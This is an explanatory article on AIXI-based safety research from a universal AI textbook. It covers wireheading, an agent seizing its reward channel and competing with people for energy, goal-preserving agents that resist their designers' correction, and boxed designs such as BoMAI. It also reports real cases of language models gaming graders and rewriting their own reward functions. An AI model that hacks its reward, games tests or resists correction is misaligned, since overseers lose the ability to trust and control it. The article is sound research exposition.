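# AIXI-Based Safety Designs in Hutter, Quarel and Catt's An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence

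## The textbook, AIXI and the problem of an agent that controls its own reward

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and honorary professor at the Australian National University, first presented it in 2000. The agent starts out ignorant of the world it acts in, learns about it from experience, and always takes the action it expects to bring the most reward in the long run. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful because its definition is exact enough that researchers can prove what the agent would do, then change the definition and prove what the altered agent would do.

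Safety researchers have worked in this way for more than a decade, and Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) devote chapter 15 of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* to safety. David Quarel was completing a doctorate at the Australian National University when the book came out, and Elliot Catt is a research scientist at DeepMind. The textbook is about five hundred pages long and takes late undergraduates from probability and computability to AIXI, then to approximations that run on real machines. The safety chapter comes after this material, just before a closing chapter on the philosophy of AI.

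The chapter is titled "AGI Safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine at about the human level. Hutter more often speaks of ASI, or artificial superintelligence, meaning a machine as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, and that term suits AIXI better. He gave a keynote titled "ASI Safety via AIXI" at the first Australian AI Safety Forum, in Sydney in November 2024. *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, his annotated list of publications, calls AIXI and its variants "ideally suited" to the rigorous study of such questions.

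The keynote covered these problems and proposals in roughly this order: wireheading, where an agent tampers with its own reward or observations; random variation in the reward function; agents with no incentive to change their goals; pessimistic agents that leave risky decisions to a human mentor; short-sighted agents with no use for power; and agents that prefer to shut down once they grow too capable. The random variation guards against over-optimisation, in which an agent pushes a slightly wrong objective to its extreme. Most of the other proposals address faults visible in AIXI's defining equation.

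### The AIXI equation

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle $t$ it sends out an action $a_t$ and gets back an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. Everything that has passed before cycle $t$ makes up the history,

$$h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \, a_2 o_2 r_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}.$$

A world model $\nu$ is a hypothesis about which observation and reward will follow each action. Given the history and an action, it assigns a probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ to each possible observation and reward. The product of the probabilities it assigned to what actually happened in each cycle, written $\nu(h_{<t})$, measures how well the model has fitted so far.

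AIXI entertains every computable world model at once. Before any experience, each model has the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. This is Occam's razor in numerical form: a model that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with 1/1024 of the rival's weight, but it does start with something. Experience then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. After the history $h_{<t}$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

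$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h_{<t})}{\sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(h_{<t})},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the world models $\rho$ and makes the weights add up to one. The agent's own forecast, $\xi$, is the weighted average of all the models' forecasts:

$$\xi(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h_{<t})\,\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t).$$

What remains is to choose. Let $m$ be the last cycle that counts. AIXI takes the action

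$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,(r_t + \dots + r_m) \prod_{k=t}^{m} \xi(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The product is the probability the agent assigns to one particular future, and the bracket is the total reward in that future. Each $\sum$ averages over the world's possible responses, and each $\max$ picks the best action given what the agent will know by then. The leftmost $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. The agent explores without separate instruction, because resolving uncertainty raises an action's value whenever the agent expects the answer to increase later rewards.

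*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report Hutter co-authored, treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. It relies on the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, but a specialised program can still beat it at a given task.

The agent cannot be computed, because finding $K(\nu)$ requires knowing which shorter programs ever finish, and Turing showed that no general procedure can determine that. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$. Its computing time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. When $l$ is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, $2^l$ has 302 digits.

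### Why such an agent would take over its reward

AIXI's equation has no term for the task its designers want done. They may want a clean warehouse or a cure for a disease, but AIXI maximises the sum of the numbers arriving at its reward input. If the agent has learned that some course of action puts the highest number on that input in every cycle, the formula selects it. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes this problem as an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor". Everitt and Hutter think it makes reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, unsuitable for giving goals to very intelligent machines.

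Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave the problem a standard form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They asked which agents would use a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to turn any incoming signal into any other. A reward-maximising agent would use it to show itself the highest reward for ever. A goal-seeking agent would also use it if it recognises the goal by what it observes, and an agent that seeks to predict its observations would use it because a constant signal is perfectly predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would not use it, because a signal it wrote itself cannot rule out any hypothesis about the world. The problem therefore extends beyond reward maximisers to other agents that judge their success by an input they can forge.

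The delusion box is a gift to the agent, and one might reply that engineers should simply not supply one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, offered a more general argument. A reward is a message about something else, say a satisfied customer, and they hold that the agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. Their case rests on six assumptions, which in paraphrase are these:

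1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its rewards come from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong inbuilt bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the signal itself.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules a feat out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve it.
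6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a contest, if winning is possible at all.

The first four lead the agent as far as tampering with its reward. Suppose a machine sorts parcels, and each evening an operator inspects the shelves and types 1 into a terminal if they are in order and 0 if not. The machine receives that number as its reward. Two world models fit the record: the task model, in which reward is 1 exactly when the shelves are in order, and the number model, in which reward is whatever anyone has typed. While the operator is careful and honest, the two models make identical predictions, so each day multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. If the task model is ten bits simpler, it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the number model and keeps that ratio after a thousand such days.

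The machine can tell them apart by leaving the parcels in a heap one day and typing a 1 itself. Suppose that honest work earns the reward on nine days in ten. If the task model is right, the experiment costs an expected 0.9, once. If the number model is right, typing gains 0.1 a day for as long as the machine lasts. With $m$ days to go, and no penalty for the attempt, the experiment pays when

$$\tfrac{1}{1025} \times 0.1\,m \;>\; \tfrac{1024}{1025} \times 0.9,$$

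that is, when more than 9,216 days remain. A machine that plans over 100,000 days makes the attempt although it is 99.9 per cent confident that the attempt will fail. The reward arrives, the task model had given that event no chance, and its weight falls to zero. From then on the parcels are of no interest. A machine that plans one week ahead would never have tried, which is why a short horizon figures in one of the designs, BoMAI.

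More careful feedback does not fix this, because the reward the agent receives always equals the number in the channel, so no history can count against the number model. If the operator catches the machine and types 0, the number model also predicted a 0. The penalty may deter the machine while the operator still controls the terminal, but the machine learns nothing about parcels from it. An honest mistake makes things worse, since a 0 typed on a day when the shelves are tidy refutes the task model but not the number model. Only the prior can count against the number model, which is why the third assumption matters so much.

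None of this endangers anyone yet. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the argument, describes an agent that uses a camera to watch a magic box displaying how good the world is. The agent slips a sheet of paper in front of the camera, learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, and then works to keep a 1 in view forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans threaten the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk a little further. Under the last two assumptions, the agent can win the resulting competition with people for energy, leaving them none.

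Hutter treats it as a conjecture that a wireheaded agent would keep protecting itself and gathering resources, and students are welcome to prove or refute it. The agent might instead settle into a simple loop of actions and do nothing else. That seems less likely for AIXI with a long horizon, because any remaining chance of losing the reward channel lowers the expected sum of rewards it maximises.

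### Whether trained systems pursue reward

In the best-known objection, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner agrees that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", barring something like a constant reward, but sees no reason to think that real training leads towards AIXI. Turner has in mind common methods called policy-gradient methods, in which reward changes a neural network by making the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. The robot may later work out that pressing a certain button triggers the reward. On Turner's account, it won't press the button, because it has no history of acting for the sake of that button and can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a machine that cares about buttons and leaves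 rubbish lying.

Turner also argues that training need not select for reward-seekers, even if they score highest. Training selects equally for anything that goes along with reward, such as reaching the goal, and evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. The theorems showing that learning algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy assume that the learner tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

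Cohen has responded to this line of criticism by arguing that a system's ultimate motives don't matter. If the system refines its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it will act on the reward channel whatever its deeper reason for wanting to succeed. Critics offer the counterexample of a monk who believes that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because he knows what it would do to his aims. The two sides disagree about what kind of agent is considering the experiment with the terminal. Cohen's agent is still uncertain what it is working for, so it would learn from the experiment, while Turner's already has an aim that the experiment would threaten. Which description fits a given machine depends on how it was trained and can't be determined from the equation for AIXI.

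A second objection is that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. It appears in a comment on the launch announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation whose founders believe that agents trained by reward over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they say the claim needs more rigour. The commenter writes that developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. A learner that ends up ignoring what the signal was for hasn't solved their problem, so it is no surprise that it goes wrong. People know that their own observations reach them through eyes and nerves, and they still learn what others want. On the commenter's account, developers settled on pretraining followed by short episodes of reinforcement learning with a fairly secure reward channel because this method conveys their wishes tolerably well, and they would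 replace it only with another method that also conveys them.

That is a fair description of current practice, but it gives no guarantee for longer tasks, which is where the 2026 replies begin. Cole Wyeth, a researcher at AIXI Labs, discusses Turner's objection in the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026). Wyeth accepts that models do not receive rewards while they work today, but says that laboratories want them to keep learning on the job, with many updates during a task that lasts weeks. A competent system could then tell from the updates how it was doing, so developers might as well show it the rewards directly. Wyeth lists three ways the system might still come to pursue something other than reward: a change in how rewards work between training and use, a change of outlook as the system reflects on itself, or a proxy that matched reward throughout training and later stops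 matching it. Discussions with Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about the last two. The argument is that a system that has received reward across very many kinds of task should generalise to pursuing reward, and that if a mere change of date could break its goal, there is no clear reason why it would not also break its abilities.

One answer is that skills such as planning and programming serve almost any goal, so a system can lose the intended goal and keep the skills. Wyeth is in any case not confident of the conclusion. Cohen adds in the same thread that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework. Inner misalignment is when a trained system pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on, and Cohen does not think it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far models tuned by reinforcement learning come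 to plan the way AIXI does.

The evidence from language models is mixed, partly because "reward hacking" can mean either finding an unintended way to score well or pursuing the score for its own sake. Unintended shortcuts are common. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model, asked to write a faster program, instead searched the scoring software's memory for the already computed answer and submitted that. Pursuit of the score for its own sake is much harder to find. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), a model trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game was given the chance to rewrite its own reward function, and did so in well under one per cent of about 33,000 trials.

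Turner thinks that result supports the 2022 essay, but now rates the pursuit of reward as more likely than before, because a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen the reasoning about reward it picked up there. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, gives some support to this worry. They fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating at small tasks. The models then preferred ignorant graders and, when asked to write their own reward functions, wrote ones that gave the maximum reward. Because the models were trained to imitate examples, the study shows that a model can acquire such a disposition, but not whether ordinary reinforcement learning would instil it.

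## Learning values from reward, and keeping goals fixed under self-modification

One way to stop an agent from seizing its reward channel is to give it a goal other than reward. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed agents that maximise a utility function, which scores states of the world. A chess agent of this kind values a won position, so it gains nothing by rigging a sensor to report a win. But somebody has to write the function down, which is easy enough for chess and very hard for "make people happy". It is harder still when the function's input is the internal states of a neural network that nobody can interpret. Reward is simpler to use, because the operator only has to react to results. Everitt and Hutter tried to combine the two approaches in value reinforcement learning, where the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

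### Reward as evidence

In the model, the agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The operator judges the state by the true utility function $u^*$ and sends the reward $u^*(s)$, which reaches the agent through its sensors. The condition of the sensors is part of the state. Intact sensors pass the reward on unchanged, while rigged ones might turn every reward into a 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, is an ordinary world model: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ the probability that the agent will then see reward $r$, tampering included. The second, $C(u)$, is a prior over candidate utility functions. After seeing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent drops every candidate that would have given $s$ a different score and rescales the rest:

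$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s) = r]}{C(r \mid s)}, \qquad C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u'} C(u')\,[u'(s) = r].$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is the expected utility of its outcome, judged by the beliefs the agent will hold once the reward has arrived:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r).$$

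This does not remove the incentive for wireheading, although it seems to. Once the agent has seen reward $r$, every remaining candidate utility function gives the state a score of exactly $r$, so the expected utility is also $r$. The formula therefore reduces to expected reward, and the agent behaves just like the reward maximiser it was meant to replace.

In the paper's example of this problem, a chess agent can either reach a quiet position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions, which both assign 0 to the quiet position. For a loss, $u_1$ assigns −1 and $u_2$ assigns +1. The agent rightly thinks $u_1$ is more likely, with a prior of 2/3 against 1/3. But it can also lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. It would then see a reward of 1 in a lost game, which only $u_2$ can explain, so its posterior for $u_2$ would rise to 1. The loss would then have value $V = 1$,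 compared with 0 for the quiet position, so the agent loses on purpose to create evidence for $u_2$.

### A constraint on actions

The agent's two sets of beliefs disagree about the jammed sensor. According to $B$, a reward of 1 is certain. According to $C$, it has probability 1/3, the prior weight of the only candidate that would award it. Everitt and Hutter turn this disagreement into a rule. An action is *consistency preserving* if, for every state $s$ with $B(s \mid a) > 0$ and every reward $r$,

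$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s),$$

and the agent may choose only among such actions. The designer needs no list of forbidden acts and no way of reading from the agent's internal state whether its sensors are intact. It is enough to query two probabilities and compare them.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value of an action simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{u} C(u) \sum_{s} u(s)\,B(s \mid a).$$

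The proof takes one step. Replacing $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$ cancels the denominator of the posterior, so the agent's expected posterior equals its prior. Observed reward drops out of the formula, and the agent therefore gains nothing by forging it. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives changes its beliefs. Similarly, opening a fridge can tell you whether there is milk inside, but planning to open it shouldn't make you expect to become more confident that there is, unless you also plan to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

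In the chess example, losing with intact sensors passes the test, since both sets of beliefs give −1 a probability of 2/3 and +1 a probability of 1/3. Losing this way has a value of $-\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. Losing with the sensor jammed at 1 fails the test. The quiet position with intact sensors passes and has a value of 0, which is higher than the value of losing, so the agent now tries not to lose.

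The result assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensors are intact, that at least one action passes the test, and that the sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. The last assumption is why the agent can treat the rewards it sees as the operator's real judgement.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five ordinary situations with one of four sensor conditions: intact, sign reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could move directly to any state. The reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent first inferred its prior over utility functions from two states known to have intact sensors. Under most settings, none of the actions then available to it tampered with the sensor. The definitions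 nearly guarantee this outcome, so the experiment mainly shows that the prior can be recovered in practice, at least for ten functions.

### Where the construction is weak

That recovery matters because agreement between $B$ and $C$ is the hardest assumption to meet. A designer who starts from $B$ can put the agent in a few trusted situations, record the rewards it predicts, and solve a set of linear equations for $C(u)$. This works for a finite set of candidate utility functions, but Everitt and Hutter leave infinite classes as an open problem. A designer who starts from $C$ has to specify how the observed reward depends on the condition of the sensors. Anyone who can do that could instead have the agent maximise the reward as it was before any tampering, and would not need the constraint.

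The equality is also very strict, since it must hold in every state the action could lead to, however improbable. An agent that weighs all computable world models, as AIXI does, will give some tiny probability to a short circuit after almost any action, so perhaps no action satisfies the equality. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the equality might hold on average instead, but they prove nothing for that version. They also don't extend the theorem beyond one action and one reward, although an agent with a long future has far more opportunity to tamper.

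The choice of candidate utility functions raises the same difficulty as the parcel machine's number model, which no reward could refute. One candidate gives each state whatever score the sensor displays. Every observed reward agrees with it, but an agent maximizing it would favor a jammed sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little prior weight to matter. They also sketch a narrower class of functions, which apply the same scoring rule to every small piece of the agent's representation of the world and add up the results. A sensor is a small piece, so its condition would hardly affect the total. But this assumes that people care equally about all parts of the world, which they plainly don't.

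### Rewards that are wrong without tampering

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, allow for sensors that fail without deliberate interference, as when a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They prove that no agent can do well in every possible world if the errors can take any form. For each world, there is then another in which every true reward $r$ is replaced by $1 - r$ but the faulty sensors show the agent the same rewards as before. Any gain in one world is a loss in the other, so the agent's worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They therefore assume that at most $q$ of the $|S|$ states misreport and that good states are plentiful, and have the agent optimise less hard. A *quantilising* agent, Jessica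 Taylor's idea, picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If it can stay in any state it chooses, its average regret is at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/|S|})^2$, or about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt. In a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile and four good ones, a standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.009 and a quantilising agent averaged 0.765. The method does need many good states, since the same quantilising agent averaged only 0.049 when there was one good tile.

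The paper also shows that, under the same favourable assumptions, a value-learning agent that uses reward only as evidence can still have nearly the worst possible regret. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a reward that is too high. It needs evidence from other states, as when the robot asks a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. If the agent can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be reliable or from more than $2q$ different states, it can find the true rewards, and its average regret falls to zero. Stories about what people value could supply such evidence, as could careful human evaluations in the laboratory. This is probably the more useful result for a designer, since it calls for better feedback rather than an agent that accepts a less than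 optimal outcome.

### Changing the goal itself

Even an agent with perfectly accurate sensors might rewrite the function that scores their readings. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives two models of self-modification. In the policy model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy that the agent will follow from the next cycle on. In the utility model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. Both models let the agent make any change at any time. A real machine could do less, so a guarantee that holds in these models should also cover less capable agents.

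The agent's behaviour depends on two details of its value function: which utility function scores the future, and which policy it assumes will be acting then. Let $u_t$ be the current utility function and $u_{t+1}$ the one the action installs. Let $\pi$ be the policy under evaluation, $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy the action installs, $h$ the history after the current cycle, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The three value functions in the paper give an action these values:

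$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(h) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

In each line, $V$ is the value function for that line's type of agent. The ignorant and realistic agents keep using $u_t$ to score all later cycles.

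Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, one game per cycle, with utility 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It wins half its games, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It then finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain string in place of a move. An agent with that function has no reason to prefer one move to another, so we assume it loses every game from then on. The scenario comes from the paper, and the numbers are added here for illustration.

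| Value function | Keep the goal | Switch to the easy goal | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent scores the future with the new function, which gives everything the maximum score. The ignorant agent uses the old function but assumes it will keep playing well, so the switch seems to make no difference. It might therefore switch functions or damage its own program by accident. The realistic agent counts half a point for the game in progress and nothing for all the games its successor will lose.

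Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the easy goal at every step is always an optimal policy, even if the agent correctly foresees how its later self will act. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The agent would reject a policy that does worse after some possible observation, because adopting it would lower the expected value. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, and the theorems show which kinds of agent would do so.

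The guarantee covers only the utility function. A realistic agent whose utility is the last reward received will keep that goal, but may reprogram the chess server to send it a reward of 1. The guarantee also requires the agent to know beforehand what each modification would do to it, which the model assumes.

The drawback is that the agent will also resist if its designers got the original function wrong and want to replace it, because the replacement looks as bad under its current function as the easy goal did in the table. For the same reason, a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want has reason to switch off the learning and keep the function it has. The constrained agent of value reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it evaluates actions from the start by what it will later believe about utility. This helps only if the designers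 included the true utility function among its candidates; otherwise, the agent has no more reason to welcome correction than before.

### An agent outside the world it models

AIXI itself cannot be realistic. Its equation assumes that the same maximisation will keep choosing actions until the last cycle, whatever happens to the hardware, and Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on this assumption are typically ignorant. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call them "dualistic", because they exist outside their environment and only exchange signals with it. AIXI is like somebody playing a video game, who has no reason to fear that the game will damage his brain. But a machine that approximated AIXI would be a physical object inside its environment, and the usual worry is that it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. None of AIXI's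 world models can contain AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

Hutter has argued in conversation with Cole Wyeth that AIXI would leave the anvil alone. For centuries people believed that an immaterial soul moved their bodies, yet they mostly managed not to destroy themselves. They learned from pain and experience, and engineers could teach AIXI in the same way by lowering its reward whenever its body was at risk. A character in the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* proposes much the same thing, taking away a little reward as the agent starts to lift the anvil. The objection in the dialogue is that AIXI would learn to avoid anvils but remain certain that no damage to its body could corrupt its memories. Hutter's argument seems sound for dangers that the agent can first meet in a mild form or that engineers have thought of. It is weaker for dangers that come without warning,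 such as a change to the agent's software that causes no pain.

For a long time both sides argued without theorems. Wyeth (2025) looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and could not find one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) then analysed the most obvious repair, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence generated by the same laws. In one very simple world, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives approaches zero. Ordinary AIXI includes this world among its models from the start, so its total stays above a fixed positive number.

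This result is less damning than it sounds, because the troublesome sequences are uncomputable and Wyeth and Hutter chose them adversarially. Joint AIXI might never produce one when it chooses its own actions, and nobody knows whether it learns properly in that case. The forecast probabilities in this theory can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. But if the agent rescales them to add up to exactly one, it learns to predict any computable deterministic world, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds with chance in them, but the question is open.

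They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised in 2015. It gives the world models access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines which can themselves consult the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, uses such oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's responses. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can therefore both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. In classical game theory, both would betray.

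Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call its serious limitation. It is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which a machine uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The theorems on self-modification don't settle this, since they assume an agent that already computes its best policy and so has nothing to gain from thinking better.

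## BoMAI, and agents that prefer to shut down

An agent that keeps its goal may still seek power, and a reward maximiser seeks it to control the reward channel. BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", still maximises reward, but it is designed so that gaining power cannot increase its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) and extended it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). Like AIXI, BoMAI requires far too much computation for any computer to run.

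### A room with one door

The computer stands in a sealed room with an operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types back more text and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps come in episodes of length $m$. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer first completes the episode by recording a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open. It locks again when an operator starts the next episode. At step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent maximises

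$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}\,],$$

the expected reward for the rest of that episode.

Suppose the agent thought of a way to gain money, computers or allies in the outside world. No information leaves the room while the door is shut, so the plan can only start with something the operator does after leaving, when the agent has already received all its rewards for the episode. The plan might raise the rewards of later episodes, but the agent gives those no weight when choosing its current actions. If the plan needs the operator to leave early, the agent also loses rewards from the current episode. In an episode of 20 steps, opening the door after step 12 forfeits the last eight rewards. AIXI with a long horizon would find the same plan useful in the same room, because it would count the later episodes too.

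The operator judges work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. For safety, Cohen and colleagues rely on the walls around the operator, not on the operator's presence. In their design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside to block radio signals. They think a large company could afford this setup.

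### Which reward the agent expects

This argument is about the actual room, but the agent acts on a world model that it has to learn, and the argument can fail even if that model predicts accurately. The rewards are final by the time the door opens, but they are stored in computer memory, which somebody could alter later. The agent could learn a model in which its reward is what the operator typed, or one in which its reward is whatever the memory cell ends up containing. As long as nobody tampers with the cell, both models predict the same rewards, as the task model and the number model did for the parcel machine. An agent that believed the second model might try to persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that would later change the cell.

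Since experience cannot separate the two models, Cohen and colleagues separate them in the prior. Each world model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The other has $\ell$ cells and is the only one available while the machine reads the agent's actions and writes out the rewards. If a model makes the episode's rewards depend on what happens after the operator leaves, it has to work out those events before the episode is over, in the small memory. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that work for later. The prior weight of a model is

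$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}}{S^2 N_S}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $S$ is the number of internal states of the machine and $N_S$ the number of machines with that many states. A smaller $\beta$ means a harsher penalty on memory. When $\beta$ is 1/2, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight to about a thousandth; when $\beta$ is 1/10, they reduce it to a ten-billionth.

Cohen and colleagues call a world model *benign* if its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events influenced by the episode's actions. Their safety proof assumes that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. The reasoning is that such a model must keep track of the outside world as well as the room.

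They looked for evidence on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they found the above-median entry with the smallest neural network and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables describing the task. Widths were between 8 and 24 for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks with 24 variables each. They acknowledge that this is weak support. One walking network is four times as wide as the other despite the equal number of variables, and the width of a network that controls a simulated robot is only a rough guide to the memory a world model needs. They propose a closer test that would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

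### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI also needs to explore, so a second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. Letting a very curious agent explore on its own would be dangerous. Cohen remarked in an online discussion of the design that such an agent might try killing everyone just to check whether this worked as a cheat code. BoMAI calls on the mentor when it expects to learn something, whereas the pessimistic agents in the next section do so out of caution.

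The agent keeps a weight $w$ for each combination of a world model and a guess at the mentor's policy. Before an episode, it calculates how far it expects those weights to move if the mentor takes over:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum w' \log \frac{w'}{w}\Big], \qquad p = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}.$$

Here $w'$ is the weight after the episode, $\eta$ is a constant set by the designer, and $p$ is the probability that the mentor takes over. If $\eta$ is 2 and the expected gain is 0.05, the mentor takes over with probability 1/10.

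The theorems about performance assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the candidates with positive weight, and that the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the probability of exploring in episode $i$. The first theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2 < \infty.$$

The proof relies on there being only a finite amount of information to learn. An episode yields on average at least $p_i$ times the expected information gain from exploring, and this product is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The probability of exploring therefore falls to zero, though the agent may keep calling the mentor at longer and longer intervals. For example, exploration probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would satisfy the theorem.

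The agent's predictions also become accurate in the limit, both for the mentor's way of acting and for its own. Since it picks the policy that its model rates highest, it cannot keep doing noticeably worse than the mentor. If $V^B_i$ is BoMAI's true expected reward in episode $i$ and $V^h_i$ the mentor's from the same starting point, then with probability 1

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\,(V^B_i - V^h_i) \ge 0.$$

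Cohen and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the agent would do far better than the mentor, because no human learns everything they could from their observations.

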